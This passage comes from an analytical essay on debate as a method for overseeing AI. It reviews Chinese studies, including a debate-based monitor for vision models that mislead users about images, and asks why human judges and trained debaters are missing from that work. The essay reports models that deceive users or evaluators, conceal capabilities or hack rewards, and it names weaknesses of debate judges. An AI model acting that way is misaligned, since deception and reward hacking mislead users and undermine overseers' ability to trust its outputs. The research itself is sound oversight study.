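The higher levels did not help consistently. In three of the four settings, accuracy fell when people read second-order critiques. In the fourth, it fell one level earlier and then rose. Each fall was only one to three questions, too few to show that higher levels do harm, but most of the gains from critiques were just as small. The claim that people "consistently" beat the model's previous output also has two exceptions, both in English. Confidence did not always track accuracy. On the English test with the smaller model,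 people became slightly more confident at the last level but got two more questions wrong.

People reading two answers outscored the model that wrote them in all four settings, although the model knew more than they did. This is the study's most important result for supervision, but the margins are narrow, from one question to four and a half. The study also did not compare people with a vote among the model's own answers, which would show whether a person added anything that more sampling could not.

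Models were worse than people at judging critiques. When Qwen2.5-14B read one right and one wrong answer to a hard question, it gave the right answer 55.5% of the time. When both were wrong, it did so only 1.1% of the time. By the third level, its accuracy when one input was right and the other wrong was 52.3%. A developer who hoped to replace the annotators with a model would gain little from the extra levels.

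Wen and colleagues write that their method, unlike debate, is not a zero-sum game and lets the judge reject both sides or accept an answer the two sides agree on. They see the methods as similar in that both follow a single line of argument downwards instead of breaking a problem into all its parts.

The judge benefits from being free to reject both sides, since both models can be wrong. But without a zero-sum game, a critic gains nothing by exposing an error. The critics in the experiments were ordinary models with no motive to mislead, so the results measure how well people can use honest criticism. The researchers do not claim that the method would eliminate reward hacking.

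### Debate over images

Fang and colleagues, at Peking University, use debate to detect when models deceive people about pictures. They define deception as a reply that misrepresents how the model interpreted the picture in its reasoning. In one case, a user who trusts AI asks for an advertisement based on photographs of a beach. The model notices pollution in the photographs but writes only about the attractive parts. If it had missed the pollution, the omission would be a mistake rather than deception.

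The team wrote 1,013 such cases and tested monitoring methods on 582 of them. In a debate, one side argues that a reply is deceptive and the other that it is not. Each side can zoom in on the picture, draw boxes on it or estimate distances, and must support its argument with the results. A judge then reads the case and the debate and gives a verdict.

The judge in every debate is a model rather than a person. Human experts labelled the replies beforehand, and the debate's verdicts are scored against those labels. To check the labels, other people assessed the cases without knowing which model had written each reply, and they agreed with the original labels 85% of the time.

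| Model | One direct verdict | Majority vote | Debate in words only | Debate with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% (0.30) | 59.0% (0.27) | 73.5% (0.43) | 76.0% (0.46) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% (0.48) | 80.0% (0.52) | 79.9% (0.46) | 82.2% (0.52) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1% (0.41) | 77.5% (0.45) | 74.5% (0.42) | 80.0% (0.50) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.6% (0.35) | 69.2% (0.40) | 72.0% (0.43) | 77.3% (0.49) |

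The figures are accuracy against the human labels, with Cohen's kappa in brackets. Debate with images had the highest accuracy for every model. GPT-4o improved the most, but from a very low base. The published error rates imply that about 71% of the replies were deceptive, so a monitor that called every reply deceptive would have been more accurate than GPT-4o's direct verdicts. For Gemini, debate with images had the same kappa as a majority vote of only three models' verdicts.

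Adding more debaters revealed a weakness in the judge, which responds to how many debaters take a side and not just to what they show it. When two argued that a reply was deceptive and one that it was honest, the judge caught 82.5% of the deceptive replies. When the split was reversed, it caught 57.2%. Fang and colleagues suggest using the ratio of debaters on each side to tune how strict the monitor is.

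The purpose here is clearly oversight, unlike in ChatEval, but the tests look much like those for a grading panel. They measure agreement with human labels, and the main experiments do not pair strong debaters with a weaker judge. The results show that debate can make a monitor more accurate when it is about as capable as the model it watches, but they do not establish how a weaker monitor would fare.

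The paper also contains some theory, which is unusual in Chinese work on debate. Each debater's score is +1 if the judge accepts its side and −1 otherwise, minus a small cost for every operation on the image. The researchers argue that deceiving the judge takes more evidence than telling the truth:

evidence needed to deceive ≥ evidence needed for the truth + Δ, where Δ > 0.

Their reasons are that a deceptive debater has to leave out contradictory evidence, draw attention away from the parts of the picture that contain it, and keep its invented evidence consistent. This applies the 2018 claim about lies and refutations to pictures. It is plausible for the polluted beach, where zooming in on the litter is enough to refute the lie. But these reasons explain why lying ought to be difficult, which does not establish that Δ is always positive. The inequality also concerns false claims about what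 a picture contains, while the monitor has to decide whether the model misrepresented what it had seen. The model's written reasoning is better evidence of that than the picture.

### What is missing

Unlike Carro and colleagues' experiment, none of the four studies had people judge a debate between AI systems. Wen's annotators judged answers and critiques by models that were not defending a side, and the people in the Peking study labelled replies without reading any debate.

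None of these studies trained debaters on a judge's verdicts either. The Beijing, Alibaba and Peking teams all prompted existing models, and although the Peking paper's scoring rule defines a debater's objective, the team didn't use it for training. Sang and colleagues name tuning the debaters as a next step. Other research does try to improve models' debating skill. *InspireDebate* (2025), for example, aims to do so using an evaluation that covers several dimensions. But oversight research needs to study more than debating skill, and untrained debaters cannot reveal the tricks that a model learns by training against a weaker judge.

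The four papers contain little theory. Fang and colleagues borrow the premise that lying is harder and cite the work on doubly-efficient debate, but none of the papers proves when an honest debater can win before a limited judge, or how much computation it would need. They also do not discuss obfuscated arguments, the problem that has occupied Western theorists since about 2020. Tests on short science questions and photographs would rarely reveal this problem, because obfuscated arguments depend on long chains of reasoning.

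Four studies cannot prove that no other team in China has done any of this, but they do show that the missing experiments were feasible. Alibaba had strong models arguing opposite sides of a question, and Wen's team had 32 people practised in judging what stronger models wrote. Neither group showed such a debate to people with that practice.

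## Why the oversight framing is rare in Chinese debate research

The Chinese papers don't explain why they leave out human judges, trained debaters and proofs, so any explanation has to be inferred from what the researchers cite, who paid for similar work elsewhere, and what Chinese institutions ask for. The first step is to check whether China differs from other countries at all.

### Is there a national difference?

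Most Western research on multi-agent debate also ignores oversight, and Elasky and colleagues put Du's American framework in the same category as Liang's Chinese one. On this view, one research community studies debate as a reasoning aid and a smaller one studies it as a method of oversight, and researchers in China mostly belong to the first.

Oversight debate is a tiny field. Carro and colleagues name 18 works on it since 2018 in their review of earlier research, and Geoffrey Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen or Samuel Bowman co-wrote 11 of them. Irving led the 2018 proposal, Brown-Cohen worked on the theory and Google DeepMind's experiments, and Bowman worked on four experiments in which the judge could not see a text.

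Four Chinese studies may be about as many as one should expect in a field this small, so the number alone does not establish a shortage. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, podcaster Nathan Labenz's account of a visit in July 2026, reports that China produces 50 to 60 papers a month on the safety of advanced AI. Labenz puts the figure for the United States and other English-speaking countries at anywhere from 50 to a few hundred. If it is 200, Chinese output is a little over a quarter as large, and the same proportion of 18 works would be about five. If it is 50, the expected number is about 20. China's share was probably smaller in earlier years, since Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 such papers a month.

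Western researchers may also overlook the Chinese work. Neither Carro's review nor the reference list of Elasky and colleagues mentions any of the four Chinese studies.

The mix of study types is harder to explain away. The table sorts the 18 works by type and gives, for each type, the chance that four studies would include none of it if each were as likely to be of that type as a work picked at random from the list.

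| Kind of study | Number among the 18 | Chance of none in four |
|---|---|---|
| Theory or a safety case | 6 | 20% |
| People judging debates | 5 | 27% |
| Trained debaters | 3 | 48% |
| Any of the above | 14 | 0.2% |

No single gap is surprising, but four studies would rarely miss all three kinds by chance. The true chance is higher than 0.2%, because the four studies are not independent (two follow the same OpenAI experiment) and the categories were chosen with knowledge of what the Chinese studies lacked. The difference in kind still looks real, and it needs more explanation than the difference in number.

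### Research that aims for higher scores

Chinese work on multi-agent debate grew out of research on prompting, translation and text evaluation. Liang's team wanted to correct a model's persistent mistakes, and Chan's wanted more consistent grades. Researchers in these areas show that a method works by reporting a higher score on a benchmark, a fixed test with known answers. A judge weaker than the debaters will usually lower that score, so it looks like a design flaw. A human judge adds expense and makes the result harder to reproduce. Later teams adopted both the method and the benchmarks, and competed on accuracy and cost.

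This explains the aims of the Chinese papers well, but it fits Western papers equally well. Du and colleagues also wanted higher scores, and they did not study oversight even though they cited the 2018 proposal. So the origin of the work can account for a national difference only if a second community in the West took up debate for another purpose and no such community formed in China.

Researchers who pursue higher scores could also be led to work on oversight, because developers need reliable graders to train better models. Elasky and colleagues point out that in areas such as creative writing and experiment design, developers rely heavily on expert labels or on ratings by other models. Both examples they cite are Chinese technical reports, one on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and the other on Alibaba's Qwen3.

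Chinese developers know that such graders can fail. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* quotes a paper by Alibaba's Qwen team that calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's measures against reward hacking by agents. So even a company with no interest in superhuman AI would have a reason to try training with a critic. But Kenton and colleagues did not publish the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking until 2026, so Chinese companies have had little time to respond.

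### The route through weak-to-strong generalization

The two Chinese teams that combined debate with weak-to-strong generalization came to oversight through OpenAI's December 2023 paper on the subject, and both added debate to an experiment OpenAI had designed. Sang and colleagues call their study a follow-up to OpenAI's work on "superalignment", the company's name for aligning systems much more capable than people. Lang and colleagues test their method on OpenAI's weak-to-strong benchmarks.

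That experiment already uses a small model in place of the human supervisor. Sang and colleagues write that this substitution makes empirical research on the problem feasible, and Lang and colleagues adopt it to make "iterative empirical progress". A team that reuses the set-up gets the data, the measure of success and a substitute for the supervisor, so it doesn't need to recruit anyone.

Sang and colleagues also expect human supervision to matter less over time. In the first phase of their plan, people supervise models somewhat more capable than themselves, with help from other models. In the second, models are so far ahead of people that human supervision has almost no effect, and the strongest aligned model takes over as evaluator. Each new generation then supervises the next. Researchers who expect this have less reason to study how people judge debates. This is the closest any of the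 Chinese teams comes to giving a reason for leaving people out, although Sang and colleagues present it as a plan for alignment and not as a defence of their experiment.

Only half of the Chinese oversight studies took this route. Fang and colleagues came to oversight another way, as did Wen and colleagues, who did recruit people.

### A small network with its own funding

Research on debate as a method of oversight spread largely through personal contact. Elasky and colleagues, for example, were newcomers who had help from people already in the field. The two lead authors belong to Palaestra Research, and the third is independent. They had support from Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, and free use of models from the company Thinking Machines. They thank a mentor, as well as Julian Michael, who led the New York University study. They built their debate software from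 code that Samuel Arnesen wrote for debate research at the same university.

ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety. China has no comparable funder. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* argues that the main obstacle is funding, and that independent AI safety research in China "has basically no money". China has 539 billionaires, but a 2016 law places charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, and donors mostly support established causes such as education and health. Another 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the security authorities.

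This money also lets researchers work on unfashionable questions. ChinaTalk notes that a young Western researcher can join a small nonprofit and spend years on an idea that neither a government nor a leading AI company considers important. Debate was such an idea for a long time, and the first experiments with human judges, in 2022, found no significant benefit. A Chinese doctoral student who needs publications and then a conventional job would have had good reason to choose another topic.

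The experiments led from Buenos Aires show that a team doesn't need to be in a rich country to do this kind of research. Carro and colleagues had funding from a Brazilian AI governance research centre and the Kairos Pathfinder Program. They also received credits to use Anthropic's models after Zurich AI Safety, a Swiss group, selected their project at an event. Most of the researchers work at universities and public research institutes.

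However, the same case is also evidence that the network matters. Three of the researchers list BAISH, an AI safety group in Buenos Aires, as an affiliation, and the credits came through another local safety group. The network had reached Argentina and could offer small but useful help. A similar experiment by a team with no such contacts would be a better test, but none of the studies discussed here is clearly one.

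Evidence from China suggests that isolation is not the whole explanation. Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University, where speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models to follow. Slides credited earlier work by Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. One large Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reports daily on American discussions of AI safety.

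Western research topics reach China. The papers that Labenz lists cover self-replication, deception, interpretability, and models that behave differently when they detect a test, but none of them studies debate. Many of the listed topics let a university team test an existing model and report a score, which suits researchers used to benchmarks. This may explain why some safety ideas spread faster than others even if Chinese researchers know about all of them, though the inference rests on a short list.

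Funding also explains less than ChinaTalk's account might suggest. A lack of money may have kept a specialist community from forming, but it cannot have stopped a university group from running one modest experiment. Chinese universities and state-backed laboratories publish dozens of safety papers a month without a large independent sector. A debate study would not necessarily damage a career either, since AAAI accepted Lang's paper for its alignment track and NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, accepted Carro's.

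### What Chinese institutions mean by AI safety

Chinese institutions may have been focused on other problems. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that China's first national standards on AI security, completed in 2025, address current harms rather than emerging risks from the most advanced models. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 2026 report on AI agents by TC260, the committee that drafts such standards. The report mainly covers operational risks such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another.

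Some influential people also think superhuman AI is far off. *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* (Colville, 2026) reports that Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, expects AI to need at least 20 more years to match people. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said it would not surpass them for "a very long time". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that very advanced AI could escape control, but gives the risk medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely soon. People who hold these views would see little urgency in research on supervising superhuman systems.

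Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework makes this explanation less convincing. China published it on September 14, 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the framework's list of risks includes models that deceive their evaluators or conceal what they can do. An evaluator whom a model can deceive is in much the same position as the weaker judge in oversight debate.

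But official policy mostly treats control as the ability to stop a system rather than to judge its work. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a May 2026 policy on AI agents, under which developers must get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users must keep the final decision. These rules are useful when someone can recognise the behaviour as improper, but they do not help a user who has the final say over a scientific analysis and cannot tell that it is wrong. Debate is meant for that problem, and press accounts of these documents mention no method for dealing with it.

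Official priorities don't determine what universities study. Concordia AI's 2024 report found Chinese researchers testing language models for power-seeking and self-awareness a year before the first national standards, which concentrated on current harms. Concordia's *AI Safety in China #19* noted new Chinese papers on scalable oversight in early 2025.

Oversight does not seem to be off limits as a subject in Chinese AI research. Labenz did meet a professor who had published widely on AI safety but had not read *AI 2027*, an American scenario of very rapid AI progress, and called it "too political". If many researchers felt that way, they might do oversight research but describe it in other terms. But Lang and colleagues, who work for a large company, open their abstract by saying that future models will surpass human abilities and that people will be able to supervise them only weakly, and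 Sang and colleagues are just as direct.

An interest in superhuman AI does not necessarily lead researchers to study debate as a method of oversight either. Zeng Yi, dean of an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing, told the *People's Daily* in January 2026 that current safety methods will probably not work for superintelligent AI. Lin and colleagues, whose paper came partly from the same institute, used debate as a cheaper way to grade chatbots' replies. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told The Tribune that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". That seems a fair description of policy, but debate researchers in China were free to frame their work differently.

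### Complexity theorists and alignment researchers

Working on the theory of debate takes an unusual combination of interests, because a researcher has to know complexity theory and also believe that alignment contains problems worth proving theorems about. Irving, Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras wrote the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate and the 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate. They also wrote the 2026 paper about the judge's time, with Ilan Newman, Mario Szegedy and Simon Marshall. If no group in China combines these interests, nobody there will write such papers.

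China's best-known computer scientist, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, is prominent in both complexity theory and AI safety. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on the theory of computation. He is also a leading figure in the China AI Safety and Development Association, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

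Leading an association is different from working on a proof, however. The association is a network of existing institutions that mainly represents China in international discussions. Singer and colleagues found that it does not appear to be set up for substantial domestic work, such as testing advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute is also a government body, but in 2025 Irving wrote a research agenda for it that Carro and colleagues cite as one reason to try debates with several judges. A state institute can evidently promote this research if it employs someone who wants it done.

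A lack of links between theorists and alignment researchers is a good explanation for the missing theorems, though this lack is normal in most countries. It does not explain the missing experiments, because researchers can run those without proving anything new, as Carro's team did when it cited the existing theory and tested people.

### The cost of human judges

Human studies take more work than running a script, because researchers have to recruit and pay participants, obtain ethical approval and make sure that participants are attentive. The most convenient recruitment services are also easier to use in English. Carro and colleagues used Prolific, an online service for finding paid participants, and accepted only native English speakers. A team in China would probably need a different service and debates in Chinese.

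None of this is prohibitive. Carro's debaters each had three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge had to read no more than 600 words. If each of the 507 participants took 15 minutes and earned $12 an hour, their pay would come to about $1,500:

507 × 0.25 × 12 = 1,521.

The time and wage are assumptions, and group discussions would have taken longer, but the estimate shows the rough scale. The researchers calculated that 200 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect.

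Chinese teams can pay for this kind of work. Wen's team used annotators, and Liang's used professional translators. With annotators like Wen's, a team could have run a human-judged debate mainly by prompting the models differently and comparing debate with consultancy.

Cost is a much better explanation for the lack of debate training with human judges, because a training run needs far more verdicts than an experiment. But cost has held back Western researchers too. Kenton and colleagues used a model as the judge in their 2026 training run.

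### What would separate the explanations

The cost of human studies is the weakest explanation for the national difference. Safety priorities may have discouraged some researchers in 2023, but they are a poor explanation for choices made in 2025 and 2026. The lack of links between theorists and alignment researchers explains only the difference in theoretical work. Three compatible explanations remain for the rest. Most debate researchers everywhere work on accuracy. A small Western network continued to study debate as a method of oversight and passed on its methods. Chinese researchers who became interested in oversight often encountered it through an OpenAI experiment that needed neither people nor trained debaters. This account is an inference, and the role of the network is its weakest part because the evidence is mostly lists of authors and acknowledgements.

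A larger count of citations could show whether there is a national difference. Researchers could draw random samples of papers on multi-agent debate by Chinese and Western teams, matched by year and conference, and record which ones cite the 2018 proposal or use a weaker judge. They would need about 200 papers from each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference if the shares were 10% and 20%. If the shares were equal, the divide would be between research communities rather than countries, and the small size of the oversight field would explain most of the rest of the framing's rarity.

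The new hub at Tsinghua plans to send students abroad and host foreign researchers, which offers a way to test the network's influence. If those students return and run debates before human judges, while students who stayed do not, personal contact matters. The comparison would need to be between students who already had the same interests, since those who want to study oversight are more likely to go.

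A Chinese funder could test whether a lack of money helps explain why this research is rare by offering grants for debate experiments with human judges. Many good applications would suggest that researchers had lacked support, while very few would suggest that they are more interested in other topics. Companies' decisions about debate training will provide evidence on the role of another motive, the pursuit of higher scores. If debate training keeps reducing reward hacking, a developer such as Alibaba or DeepSeek has a commercial reason to adopt it, whatever its views on superhuman AI.

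The quickest test would be to ask Lang and colleagues whether they considered human judges, and to ask Wen and colleagues whether they considered having the models argue opposite sides.
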